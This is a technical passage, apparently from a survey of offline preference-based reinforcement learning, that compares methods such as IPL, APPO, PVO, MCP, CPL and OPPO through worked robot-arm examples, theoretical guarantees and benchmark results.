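Suppose the agent carries the cup to the tray in both segments, then lifts it onto the rack in segment A but knocks it over in segment B. With the greedy values above, A's induced rewards total 1 and B's total 0, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, training raises Q for the lift and lowers it for the swing.

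Q could fit the preference labels even if V described a bad policy, such as one where the arm often knocks the cup over later. IPL therefore alternates between two updates. The first adjusts Q to lower the preference loss on the labelled pairs. The second moves V(s) towards the higher Q-values among the recorded actions, using both labelled and unlabelled data. Most of the experiments used IQL's expectile for the second update. A variant used XQL, an offline algorithm whose V is a soft maximum over recorded actions. After training, IPL obtains a policy by weighted copying, as IQL does.

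Removing the reward network shrinks IPL to about 279,000 parameters, compared with 348,000 for IQL with a simple reward network and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer. In one-step problems, IPL reduces to direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on comparisons.

### Why IPL needs a regulariser

As with a reward model, the preference loss does not determine the constant in the induced reward. In the two-stage method, that constant stays fixed while the value function trains. In IPL, Q and V change together, so the constant can keep drifting upwards and the values may never converge.

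Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ · average of (Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²

The average gives equal weight to labelled and unlabelled data. Setting λ to 0 reduced the score from 73.6 to 10.4 on the Hopper medium-replay data and from 59.9 to 4.9 on the Walker2d medium-replay data. On recordings of several people of varying skill operating a robot arm, the score fell from 87.2 to 52.6 for lifting a block and from 57.6 to 13.8 for moving a can. The exact value of λ mattered much less than having a penalty at all. On a drawer-opening task, changing λ had little effect.

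The penalty also determines the constant added to the induced rewards, since it is lowest when they average zero. This works well for the cup on the tray, where the true rewards are 0 and 1, because subtracting a number between 0 and 1 from both leaves the best policy unchanged. But it works poorly if the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal. All segments of equal length then have the same total reward, so the penalty sets every reward to 0 and the robot has no incentive to reach the goal quickly, or at all.

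Unlabelled steps enter Q's loss only through the penalty, which pulls Q(s, a) towards γV(s′). This is a Bellman backup with a reward of zero. It spreads value from labelled segments to the rest of the data, but it also means that IPL's implied reward for unlabelled steps is zero unless the network generalises from labelled ones. APPO and PVO keep a separate reward model, so they can train on the difference between any two recorded segments, whether or not a person compared them.

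Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward that minimises the penalised preference loss. The proof assumes that this loss has a single minimum and that the underlying algorithm can find the optimal policy for any fixed reward. A two-stage method that first fits a reward model with the same penalty would have the same target, so IPL is no more conservative about rewards than that method.

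The three grips from earlier illustrate this. A won 700 of 1,000 comparisons with B, while C won its only comparison. Suppose the penalty for each comparison is 0.1 times the sum of the two grips' squared rewards. The fitted rewards are then about 0.3 for A, −0.3 for B and 1.0 for C, so a greedy policy still picks C. No other positive weight puts A ahead, because C's reward is penalized only in the one comparison that includes C.

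IPL can also be unstable because it improves its policy for an induced reward that changes whenever V changes. Hejna and Sadigh found that performance often peaked before training ended, and they describe this instability as a core limitation.

### APPO as a game

FREEHAND avoids the mistake with grip C by evaluating each policy under the least favourable plausible reward, but its search is impractical with neural networks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) introduces the algorithm APPO, which replaces the search with a game between two functions that can be trained in turn.

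The game uses the policy's return relative to the recorded behaviour, J(π; r) − J(μ; r), as FREEHAND does. One side adjusts the policy π to raise this difference. The other adjusts the reward r to lower it, but pays a penalty for disagreeing with the fitted reward model r̂ on pairs of recorded trajectories:

D(r) = average of | [r(A) − r(B)] − [r̂(A) − r̂(B)] |

APPO chooses the reward r that minimises J(π; r) − J(μ; r) + λ · D(r), where D(r) measures how much r disagrees with the labels. It allows any reward but penalises disagreement, whereas FREEHAND keeps only rewards that fit the labels within a fixed margin.

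The penalty protects the fitted rewards of actions that are common in the data. Suppose the recorded actions contain the three grips in the same proportions as the comparisons: 1,000 of A, 1,001 of B and 1 of C. If the policy always picks C, lowering C's reward by 1 lowers the policy's relative return by almost 1 but changes D by only about 0.001, because very few random pairs contain C. Lowering the reward is therefore worthwhile unless λ is above about 1,001. For a policy that always picks A, the threshold is about 1. In general, an action that makes up a share p of the data keeps its fitted reward when λ is above 1/(2p).

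With λ = 3, A keeps its reward of 0.85 and C's drops to the lower limit of −5, so the best policy picks A almost every time. If λ is far below 1, any policy can be given a bad reward, so the best policy reproduces the data, which always has a relative return of 0. If λ is above 1,001, the best policy follows the reward model and picks C.

APPO's caution about a trajectory thus depends on how often it appears in the recordings, regardless of how many labels support its reward. If C made up 20% of the recorded actions but people had compared it only once, any λ above 2.5 would preserve its inflated reward of 5. The theory assumes that there are enough labelled pairs and that they come from the same distribution as the rest of the data, which makes this unlikely. With few labels, the reward model can still be wrong about common behaviour, and the game does not correct the error.

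### Replacing the reward with a value function

Calculating J(π; r) directly would require new runs of each policy. APPO avoids this with the performance difference lemma, a standard identity that expresses the relative return using only recorded states:

J(π; r) − J(μ; r) = sum over steps of the average of [Q(s, π) − Q(s, a)]

Q is the policy's value function under r, a is the recorded action, and Q(s, π) is the average of Q over the policy's actions in the recorded state s. In the cup logs, suppose half the recorded actions at the tray are lifts and half are swings, while the policy always lifts. If the policy's actions and the recorded actions at the table always carry the cup, the two differ only at the tray, where Q averages 1 over the policy's actions and 0.5 over the recorded ones. Without discounting, the policy's relative return is therefore 0.5.

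Kang and Oh then use the induced reward for the current policy to write the penalty D in terms of Q as well. APPO never has to represent r separately, and it trains Q by minimising

sum over steps of the average of [Q(s, π) − Q(s, a)] + λ · average of | [r_Q(A) − r_Q(B)] − [r̂(A) − r̂(B)] |

The bracketed difference in the first term also appears in conservative Q-learning, which combines it with a Bellman error for each step. APPO requires agreement only on differences between trajectories.

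The full algorithm has these steps:

1. Fit the reward model r̂ to the labels and a transition model to the recorded steps.
2. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. Find the Q that minimises the loss above for the current policy.
4. Multiply the policy's probability of each action by exp(η · Q(s, a)) and rescale, which is a trust-region step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for T rounds, then return a mixture of all T policies.

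For example, if two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and η is 0.5, the probability of the better action rises from 50% to 62% in one round, and to 73% in the next if the values stay the same.

### What APPO guarantees

APPO's guarantee assumes that the data cover the best policy's complete trajectories. That policy's per-trajectory concentrability, C, is at most 10 if 10% of the recorded runs come from the policy, but can be 100 if 1% do.

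Let M be the number of labelled pairs, N the number of unlabelled pairs, H the length of a trajectory and R the largest possible return. The reward, transition and value functions must all belong to the classes that the algorithm searches. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming the transition model is not the hardest part to learn, the loss relative to the best policy is then at most on the order of

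C · κ · √(H/M) + R · H · √(H · T/N) + R · H/√T

More labels reduce the reward model's error, more trajectories reduce the error in fitting Q, and more rounds bring the policy closer to the best response to those values. As before, the factor κ is large when the labels include near-certain preferences.

Increasing the number of rounds, T, shrinks the last term of APPO's bound but increases the term for fitting Q. Halving both terms takes four times as many rounds and 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. For an allowed loss of ε, the number of unlabelled trajectories therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, while the number of labels grows as C²/ε². FREEHAND's guarantee needs a similar number of labels and only on the order of 1/ε² unlabelled trajectories, but APPO, unlike FREEHAND, can be run in practice.

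The coverage assumption limits how far the guarantee applies to suboptimal data. Reducing the share of optimal runs from 10% to 1% can multiply the number of labels required by 100. For the cup logs, C is infinite, so the guarantee does not apply.

### APPO with neural networks

The practical version uses 25-step segments. It uses the recorded next state instead of a transition model and takes the lower of two Q estimates to limit overestimation. It trains a policy network to choose actions with high Q-values and adds a bonus for randomness.

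In this version, the conservatism weight multiplies the adversarial term instead of the agreement term. A larger weight therefore makes the practical algorithm more pessimistic, the opposite of λ's effect in the theory. Kang and Oh used a weight of 0.03, which has the same effect as multiplying the agreement term by about 33. APPO learned successfully over a wide range of weights, but tuning the weight improved its performance and stability.

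The policy network can propose actions that are missing from the data, and the value estimates for the next state use these actions. The adversarial term has to keep the values of such actions down, so a badly chosen weight on this term can let overestimation return. In their later work on PVO, Kang and Oh report that APPO's training is often unstable and can fail even after tuning.

### The value alignment loss

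Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, remove the game. They start from the fact that preference labels guarantee accuracy only for pairs of trajectories. With M labels drawn from the same data, the average squared error of r̂(A) − r̂(B) is at most on the order of κ²/M, up to a logarithmic factor. No such bound holds for single steps, so the usual Bellman loss, which is meant to match r̂ at every step, has no similar guarantee.

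PVO (preference-based value optimization) replaces it with the value alignment loss, which compares the induced reward with the reward model on pairs:

average of ( [r_Q(A) − r_Q(B)] − [r̂(A) − r̂(B)] )²

This resembles APPO's agreement term, but with a square instead of an absolute value. PVO uses the induced reward for the greedy policy, so it doesn't need a separate policy during value learning.

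The alignment loss for a pair of segments equals the squared difference between their total Bellman errors. The Bellman error of a step is Q(s, a) − r̂(s, a) − γV(s′), the amount by which Q exceeds its usual target.

Suppose the errors are 0.5 and −0.1 in one segment and 0.2 and 0.2 in the other. The squared Bellman loss is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.34, so ordinary training would change Q at all four steps. Both segments have a total error of 0.4, so the alignment loss is 0 and PVO leaves Q as it is.

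### What the alignment loss tolerates

This tolerance can protect the value function from mistakes in the reward model. In the earlier case, the grip and the lift always appear together, and the reward model assigns 0.5 to each instead of 0 and 1. A correct Q then has Bellman errors of −0.5 and 0.5. These cancel, so the alignment loss does not penalize the correct values, whereas the ordinary loss would push Q towards the wrong rewards.

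The same property can discard useful information. Even if the reward model correctly gives all the credit to the lift, the alignment loss does not penalise a Q that divides the credit equally. As before, such values can favour an arm that grips and lets go forever. The labels and the loss do not determine which Q is learned, so the result depends on how the network generalises.

The protection also ends if some recorded segments show a grip without a lift. The reward model then scores those segments 0.5 too high, and the loss transfers this error to Q. The alignment loss is therefore unaffected by reward errors that cancel within segments, but not by errors that change the differences between segments.

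Errors that are equal at every step also add nothing to the training loss. A Bellman error of 0.5 at each step has the same effect as adding 0.5 to every reward, which in the earlier example made the arm hold the cup forever. PVO's theory avoids the problem by assuming that all runs have the same length. The robot tasks in its main experiments also have fixed-length runs, so the results are little evidence of how PVO would do on tasks that can end early.

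Kang and Oh hypothesize that the alignment loss works because it spreads reward errors over a whole trajectory, whereas ordinary backups amplify them.

### PVO's guarantee

In theory, PVO fits a reward model and a transition model, finds the Q with the lowest alignment loss, and returns the greedy policy for that Q. It adds no penalty for unfamiliar actions and does not search for the least favourable reward.

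The proof uses the fact that the greedy policy for any Q is optimal under the greedy induced reward of that Q. If this learned policy does badly under the true reward, the induced reward must differ from the true reward on either its trajectories or those of the true optimal policy. A small alignment loss keeps these differences small on the recorded data, and the coverage assumption extends this to the trajectories of both policies.

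PVO could learn the greedy policy of any value function in the class it searches, so the data must cover all of these policies, including bad ones. Kang and Oh measure this coverage with a uniform concentrability coefficient. For each candidate policy and value function, they take the ratio of the induced reward's error on the policy's trajectories to its error on the recorded pairs. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios.

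The difference from APPO's assumption can be large. In the earlier system with one state, two actions and ten steps, if rewards are additive and the behaviour policy picks the first action 90% of the time, the squared coefficient is about 0.56 for a policy that always picks the first action and 45 for one that always picks the second. If the first action is best, the relevant value is 0.56 for a guarantee that needs coverage of only the best policy, but 45 for PVO's guarantee. Since the number of labels grows with the squared coefficient, PVO's bound requires about 80 times as many labels, other things being equal.

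In return, PVO has a better rate for unlabelled data:

| Algorithm | Policies the data must cover | Labelled pairs | Unlabelled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPO | the best policy | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| PVO | every candidate greedy policy | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

Reducing the allowed loss by a factor of ten raises the upper bound on the number of unlabelled trajectories needed by a factor of 100 for PVO and 10,000 for APPO. The number APPO actually needs may grow more slowly. PVO's bound can also be weaker than APPO's when coverage is uneven, which is common in suboptimal data.

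PVO achieves its better rate by learning the greedy policy's values directly, without repeated rounds of policy updates. Squaring the loss does not explain the improvement. Kang and Oh also analyse PAC, a version of APPO with the squared alignment loss. PAC keeps the weaker kind of coverage assumption, but it still needs repeated policy updates, and its bound on unlabelled data still grows as 1/ε⁴.

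### How PVO avoids unseen actions in practice

PVO's theory handles unseen actions by assuming uniform coverage. The practical version, which the theoretical guarantee does not cover, instead uses components of IQL. It replaces the maximum in the induced reward with an expectile over recorded actions, at τ = 0.7, and the greedy policy with weighted copying. The alignment loss fits Q to the comparisons, while the expectile and the copying keep PVO close to actions in the dataset.

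In practice, PVO also uses recorded next states instead of a transition model. Kang and Oh tested a version with a learned transition model on two kinds of Meta-World data, with 500 and 1,000 labels each. The two versions' average success rates differed by at most about two percentage points, and neither version was consistently better.

The alignment loss was added to three offline algorithms, IQL, XQL and TD3+BC, to isolate its effect. Only the ordinary Bellman loss changed in each algorithm. The tests used medium-replay data from eight Meta-World tasks, with 1,000 scripted labels per task. The alignment loss improved the overall result for all three algorithms.

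Applying this change to IQL gives PVO, which raised the average success rate from 58.8% to 69.1%. Closing a box and two versions of pressing a button accounted for about 80% of the gain. Results on these three tasks varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of about 15 to 19 points for PVO. On a sweeping task, the original IQL did slightly better than PVO, at 98.8% compared with 94.1%.

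The two versions of each algorithm differ only in the alignment loss, so this is good evidence that the loss helps on these datasets. The gain could come from ignoring errors in how the reward model divides credit, from ignoring its arbitrary constant, or from training on whole segments, and the experiment does not show which. Repeating the comparison with true rewards would help show whether the benefit depends on reward errors. All three algorithms also have their own protection against unfamiliar actions, so the experiment does not suggest that the alignment loss can replace that protection.

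### Model-based conservative planning

APPO's adversary changes the reward through the value function. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to both the reward and the environment, without using a value function to represent them. Their algorithm, model-based conservative planning (MCP), fits a reward model r̂ and a transition model P̂. It then looks for the policy π that does best when another reward r and transition model P minimise

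J(π; r, P) − J(reference; r) + λ₁ · (disagreement with r̂ on pairs) + λ₂ · (disagreement with P̂ on recorded steps)

The reference is usually the recorded behaviour. The penalty on P applies only to steps in the data, so for an action that isn't in the data, the adversary can choose a transition to a very bad state with little or no penalty, if the model class allows it. As a result, the learned policy tends to avoid such actions.

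Like APPO, MCP starts with random actions, alternates between finding the worst models and improving the policy, and returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. It estimates returns by planning with the models, so its guarantee does not require a class of value functions that contains the true ones.

Wang and Zhou prove that, after enough rounds, MCP does nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover. The remaining gap shrinks as 1/√N for N labelled pairs, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² pairs, whereas APPO needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ unlabelled trajectories. When the target is the recorded behaviour, the result is a safety guarantee that the learned policy will do at most slightly worse than that behaviour.

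Both results include a quantity that weakens the claim that covering the target policy is enough. The bound on transition errors grows with C_P + M_P, where C_P measures how poorly the data cover the target policy and M_P how poorly they cover the policies that MCP visits during training. Suppose the transition model's average error is 1% on the data but 50% on the states that one intermediate policy visits, so M_P is at least 50. With C_P = 2, raising M_P from 2 to 50 multiplies the data required for accurate transitions by 169. M_P can't be calculated before training, and it can be large even when the data cover the target policy well.

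MCP's bound therefore relies on a coverage assumption between those of APPO and PVO. The data must cover the target policy and the intermediate policies, but not every policy in a large class. Wang and Zhou also describe APPO's bound as limited to finite function classes, although Kang and Oh state that standard methods extend it to infinite ones.

The coverage requirement is weaker if the environment has a known structure. In a factored model, each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one, so the data have to cover the relevant combinations of variables instead of complete states. With 20 binary variables, two actions and two relevant variables for each part, the transition model has about 320 parameters, whereas a full table would need entries for more than a million states. Wang and Zhou prove a similar result for environments in which the next state is a linear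 function of known features plus Gaussian noise. Their bound depends on how many independent directions the recorded features span, so it can hold even with infinitely many features.

On a lever-pulling task with 1,000 labels, the algorithm made little progress without either of the two penalties. Removing the comparison with the reference made training unstable. A version that used a value function instead of planning improved at first and then got worse, which Wang and Zhou attribute to bias from model errors.

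They also varied the two penalty weights and concluded that MCP is not very sensitive to them. On a drawer-opening task, success was 99% at the best setting and at least 80% at all the others. On a harder sweeping task, success ranged from 20% to 34%, so the choice of weights can still matter when there is no environment to tune them in.

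## Keeping the policy close to the data

A behaviour constraint limits the policy, whereas pessimism changes the value estimates. In an actor–critic algorithm, the constraint also protects the value estimates, because the Bellman target for each step uses the action the policy would take at the next step.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

A common constraint is a penalty on the KL divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. For a single state, write μ(a) for the behaviour policy's probability of action a and π(a) for the learned policy's. The learned policy maximises

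Σ π(a) · Q(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/μ(a))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a multiplier c. Setting the derivative for each π(a) to zero gives

Q(a) − β · log(π(a)/μ(a)) − β − c = 0

and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = μ(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of μ(a′) · exp(Q(a′)/β) over all actions a′. This is the result given earlier for one-step problems, with Q in place of the learned reward.

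Suppose a good action appears 10% of the time in the data and its value is 1 higher than the alternatives. With β = 1, the policy chooses it with probability 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9), or 23%. With β = 0.25, the probability is 86%. The stronger constraint, β = 1, therefore makes the policy choose a worse action 77% of the time, even though the value estimates are correct. In a run with ten such steps, the policy chooses the good action at every step 22% of the time with β = 0.25 and less than once in a million runs with β = 1.

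A strong constraint reduces performance much less when the data is good. If the behaviour policy already took the good action 90% of the time, β = 1 would raise this to 96%.

Weakening the constraint lets the policy adopt rare good actions, but it can also make the policy adopt rare actions whose value is overestimated. If one recorded action in 1,000 is bad but its estimated value is 2 higher than that of the others, the policy picks it 0.7% of the time with β = 1 and 75% of the time with β = 0.25.

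### Limiting which actions the policy may use

The KL penalty is a density constraint, since it depends on how often the behaviour policy takes each action. A support constraint only rules out actions whose probability in the data is below some threshold, and the policy can choose freely among the rest. With a threshold of 5%, the two examples come out as follows:

| Constraint | Good action, 10% of the data | Overrated action, 0.1% of the data |
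|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 23% | 0.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 86% | 75% |
| Support threshold of 5% | 100% | 0% |

The threshold still has to suit the data. A threshold of 20% would also exclude the good action, and no threshold helps if the overrated action is as common as the good one.

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which allows only actions that resemble recorded ones. They prove that ordinary tabular Q-learning treats every unrecorded action as if it ended the run with a reward equal to its initial table entry. If the table starts at 5 and the best recorded action is worth 1, the algorithm always ranks the unrecorded action higher. Restricting the choice to recorded actions removes this error. In a finite environment without randomness, the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

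Motor commands are continuous, so BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions likely to occur in the data. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the policy takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value. With ten proposals, an action that makes up 10% of the data is included only 65% of the time. BCQ is equivalent to behavioural cloning if the model proposes a single action and the second network does not adjust it.

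Kumar and colleagues designed BEAR, the method in their paper on bootstrapping error, because they considered BCQ's constraint too strict. They give the example of a nearly uniform behaviour policy. A policy that has to match it will also act almost at random, even if the data are good enough to learn from. With ten equally common actions, one of them better by 1 than the rest, the KL penalty with β = 1 again gives the best action a probability of only 23%.

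They also prove a bound that separates the two costs of choosing a set of allowed policies. With γ = 0.9, the final loss is at most

90 · C · δ + 10 · L

Here δ is the average Bellman error on the data, C measures how far the allowed policies can move from the data, and L measures the value lost by excluding the best policy. Suppose δ is 0.01. If only the behaviour policy is allowed, C is 1, and with L = 0.5 the bound is 5.9. If every policy is allowed, L is 0, but with C = 20 the bound is 18. An intermediate set with C = 3 and L = 0.05 gives a bound of 3.2. A support threshold can be used to choose such a set with one number.

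In practice nobody knows the behaviour policy's exact probabilities. BEAR therefore uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to compare samples of the learned policy's actions with recorded actions, and keeps the difference small. With unlimited samples this statistic is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it is a rough substitute for a support constraint. Kumar and colleagues report that BCQ did well on expert data but generally failed to improve much on a suboptimal behaviour policy, whereas BEAR did improve on it.

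### Penalties and weighted imitation

Other methods put the constraint into the training objective. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) distinguishes explicit penalties from weighted forms of behavioural cloning.

BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor–critic) fits a model of the behaviour policy and trains the actor with an explicit penalty on its divergence from that model, such as the KL divergence. A variant also subtracts the penalty from the value targets, so a policy's estimated value is lower if it will later diverge from the behaviour policy.

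TD3+BC needs no model of the behaviour policy. Its actor outputs one action π(s) per state, and training maximises

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over recorded pairs of s and a. The second term is an ordinary imitation loss. The method divides λ by the average size of Q, so that the balance does not depend on the scale of the rewards. This is useful when the rewards come from a fitted model.

Squared distance can be a poor measure of closeness in mixed data. Suppose the robot arm has to pass a post, and half the recorded runs steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). The imitation term is lowest at 0, so it steers the arm into the post unless the Q term corrects it.

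On six AntMaze datasets, TD3+BC averages 27.3 in Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's comparison, and conservative Q-learning averages 50.6. ReBRAC, a later refinement of TD3+BC with settings tuned for each dataset, averages 76.9. An imitation penalty therefore does not prevent a method from joining parts of different runs, although the result depends heavily on the method's design and settings.

Advantage-weighted imitation reaches the KL solution without an explicit penalty. The recorded actions already occur with frequency μ, so copying each one with a weight of exp(Q/β) produces a policy proportional to μ · exp(Q/β). In the earlier example with β = 0.25, the ten good actions among 100 recorded ones have a weight of 54.6 each, and the other 90 have a weight of 1. The good actions then make up 546/636 of the total weight, or 86% again. Algorithms usually subtract V(s) from Q(s, a), which rescales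 all the weights in a state equally and keeps them from becoming too large. IQL trains its policy this way, but its β is the inverse of the one here.

### Fitting a reward, then restricting the actions

With preference data, a behaviour constraint also limits the harm from reward errors on rare actions. In the example of the three grips, grip C was one of 2,002 recorded actions, so a support threshold of 1% would exclude it however high its fitted reward was. Like APPO, the constraint does not protect against a reward model that overrates common behaviour.

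Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, apply a hard limit of this kind. Their method, PRC, has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the preference labels, with outputs between −1 and 1.
2. Train a network to predict the recorded action in each state.
3. Allow only actions within a distance r of that prediction in every dimension.
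4. Run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the fitted reward, using only the allowed actions.

In theory PRC uses a support threshold, but the practical version uses a box around a single predicted action. If an agent can pass a post on the left or the right, any box that includes both routes also includes actions that hit the post, and a smaller box excludes at least one good route.

The tests used nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with preference labels that a script sampled from the Bradley–Terry model. Cloning used no reward model. All the other methods shared the same reward model, except inverse preference learning and the true-reward baseline.

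| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 48.8 |
| Fitted reward, no constraint | 57.9 |
| Fitted reward, KL penalty | 58.9 |
| Inverse preference learning | 60.6 |
| Fitted reward with IQL | 65.3 |
| PRC | 74.4 |
| True rewards with IQL | 81.2 |

In several runs without a constraint or with the KL penalty, the return under the fitted reward rose while the true return fell. In the PRC examples that Xu and colleagues show, the two returns moved together.

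These scores overstate what PRC could achieve with a fixed dataset. Step 4 lets the policy act in the real environment or an exact simulator, although without receiving true rewards. The researchers also report the best policy seen during training, which they could identify only by measuring true returns. The experiments used a million labelled pairs, far more than people could supply for most tasks. PRC does at least keep a value function, unlike the next three methods.

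### Scoring a policy against the preferences

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, train a policy to resemble preferred segments more than rejected ones. Their method, DPPO, measures the distance between a policy and a segment by computing the expected distance between the policy's action and the recorded action at each recorded state, then averaging over the segment.

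If a person prefers A to B, the policy's score for the pair is

log σ(λ · d(B) − d(A))

With λ = 1, the score depends only on the difference between the distances. A policy with distances of 0.2 and 0.6 has the same score as one with 1.2 and 1.6, although the second is far from everything in the data. Choosing λ below 1 acts as a behaviour constraint because it breaks this tie in favour of the policy closer to the data. With λ = 0.5, the sigmoid is 0.52 for the first policy and 0.40 for the second.

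To use the unlabelled data, DPPO first trains a predictor that takes two whole segments and estimates which one a person would prefer. The predictor does not assign rewards to individual steps, so it does not have to divide credit within a segment. An extra loss term keeps the prediction near 50% for two segments that overlap almost completely, because a person could hardly distinguish them. The predictor then labels random pairs of recorded segments, and the policy trains on these labels. DPPO rounds each prediction to a definite preference, so a 51% prediction counts as much as a 99% one. An and colleagues list this rounding and the lack of a model for label noise as limitations.

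With at most 500 human comparisons per task, the average scores on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d were:

| Data | DPPO | Preference Transformer with IQL | IQL with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-expert | 102.8 | 87.1 | 92.3 |
| medium-replay | 55.0 | 48.4 | 73.2 |

DPPO did better than IQL trained with true rewards when half the data came from an expert, and much worse when the data contained many levels of skill. On two tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, DPPO averaged 75.7 and that version of IQL averaged 52.6. The hand has 24 dimensions of movement, and An and colleagues suggest that value learning works poorly with so many.

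Training without a reward model can prevent some odd failures. With 200 labels on Hopper's medium-replay data, the policy trained on Preference Transformer's rewards learned to stand still. This could happen if the constant term in the fitted reward is too high.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) replaces DPPO's distance with log-probabilities and derives its loss from the regret model, in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that the ideal policy maximises return plus α times its entropy, a measure of randomness. This is the KL problem with a uniform μ, so the optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α). With V* defined to include the entropy bonus, the formula becomes

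π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/α)

The quantity in the inner brackets is the optimal advantage, or negative regret, and it equals α · log π*(a|s). The preference model therefore needs only the policy:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α · [ Σ over A of γ^t · log π(a|s) − Σ over B of γ^t · log π(a|s) ] )

Training adjusts π to make the observed labels likely, with no reward model, value function or Bellman backup. The constant that comparisons cannot determine is no longer a problem, because adding a nonzero constant to every log-probability in a state would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons and people's preferences fit the regret model.

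With limited data, the loss can favour unseen actions as much as recorded ones. Suppose a lift beats a swing in the only comparison from a state, and a third action never appears in the data. Two policies could assign these probabilities:

| Policy | Lift | Swing | Unseen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Both policies make the lift three times as likely as the swing. With α = 1, both therefore give the label a probability of 0.75 and have the same loss, although the second policy almost always takes an action that is not in the dataset.

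CPL's conservative regulariser, adapted from DPPO, multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the sigmoid is 0.57 for the first policy and 0.23 for the second, so training favours the first. Hejna and colleagues also start by cloning the recorded behaviour, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

CPL beat IQL with a fitted reward on five of six Meta-World tasks when the data came from policies that succeeded about half the time and each segment appeared in only one comparison. On tasks with camera images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while IQL took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million.

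The labels suited CPL because a script computed regret from the value function of an agent that had learned to succeed every time, so they already contained information about long-term consequences. With human labels from D4RL, CPL scored higher than Preference Transformer on Hopper's medium-expert data (109.1 to 86.7) but lower on Walker2d's medium-replay data (48.3 to 76.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker2d labels don't follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. CPL's lack of a value function could also explain the lower score, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

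### Conditioning the policy on a preferred kind of run

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, keep the imitation of recorded behaviour separate from the choice of which behaviour to imitate. Their method, OPPO, trains three parts:

1. An encoder turns a complete trajectory into a vector z.
2. A policy receives the state and z, and learns to reproduce the trajectory that z came from. This is conditioning on hindsight, since z describes how the whole run turned out.
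3. A single vector z* represents the ideal run. Training moves z* towards the vectors of preferred trajectories and away from those of rejected ones.

For the third part, the loss on a labelled pair is

max( distance(z*, preferred) − distance(z*, rejected) + m, 0 )

where m is a fixed margin. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.8 and m is 1, the loss is 0.7, and it reaches zero once the preferred run is closer by at least 1. The labels also train the encoder, so that z captures the features people care about. At deployment the policy always receives z*. A Decision Transformer needs a target return, whereas OPPO learns its target from the comparisons.

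OPPO keeps its policy close to the data by training it only to reproduce recorded runs. On nine locomotion datasets with 50,000 scripted labels per task, OPPO averaged 79.7, while a Decision Transformer averaged 75.9 with a fitted reward and 79.4 with true rewards. With only 500 labels, OPPO's score on Hopper's medium-replay data fell from 88.9 to 68.5.

When Kang and colleagues replaced z* with the vector of the best recorded trajectory, the average fell to 64.7. They conclude that the learned policy generally does better than any trajectory in the data. The comparison does not establish this, because a policy given a trajectory's vector may reproduce that trajectory badly.

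### Joining runs without a value function

Suppose the cup logs also contain runs in which the arm leaves the cup on the table. These earn 0, as do the runs in which the arm carries the cup to the tray and then knocks it over. A person who judges by total reward has no preference between the two kinds of run, so comparing them does not train a DPPO or CPL policy to carry the cup. A Bellman backup gives carrying a value of 0.9, because in other runs the cup gets from the tray to the rack.

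CPL can learn to carry the cup if the labels favour carrying. Carrying has no regret and each step of waiting has a regret of 0.09, so a person who judges by regret will tend to prefer a short clip of carrying to one of waiting. But if the clip also includes the swing, its regret is 1, while two steps of waiting have a regret of only 0.18. The person will then usually prefer waiting, and CPL will make both carrying and swinging less likely. Because CPL doesn't use backups, it relies on the person to see the good part of a bad run in a separate clip and recognise that it is good.

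OPPO has a different problem. Its z* will resemble the embeddings of runs that start at the tray and end on the rack. In training, the policy never received such a vector while the arm was at the table, so its action there depends on how the network generalises.

The published tests give little evidence of how often this matters. AntMaze is the standard test of joining, but An and colleagues left it out because of a bug in its implementation, and the main experiments for CPL and OPPO don't include it either.

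Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible compromise. They first use the unlabelled data to learn representations of successor measures, which describe the states a policy will visit in future. They then search among these representations using the preferences, and fine-tune the result. The method needs no reward model but still predicts what follows an action, and they report that it uses preference labels more efficiently than earlier offline methods.

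### Turning rewards into comparisons

Some researchers use ideas from preference learning even when the data contain numerical rewards. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's Behavior Preference Regression (BPR) compares pairs of actions using a model of the recorded behaviour, rather than human judgments, to measure how much more common one action is than the other.

At each recorded state, BPR draws two actions from its current policy. It then adjusts the policy by least squares so that

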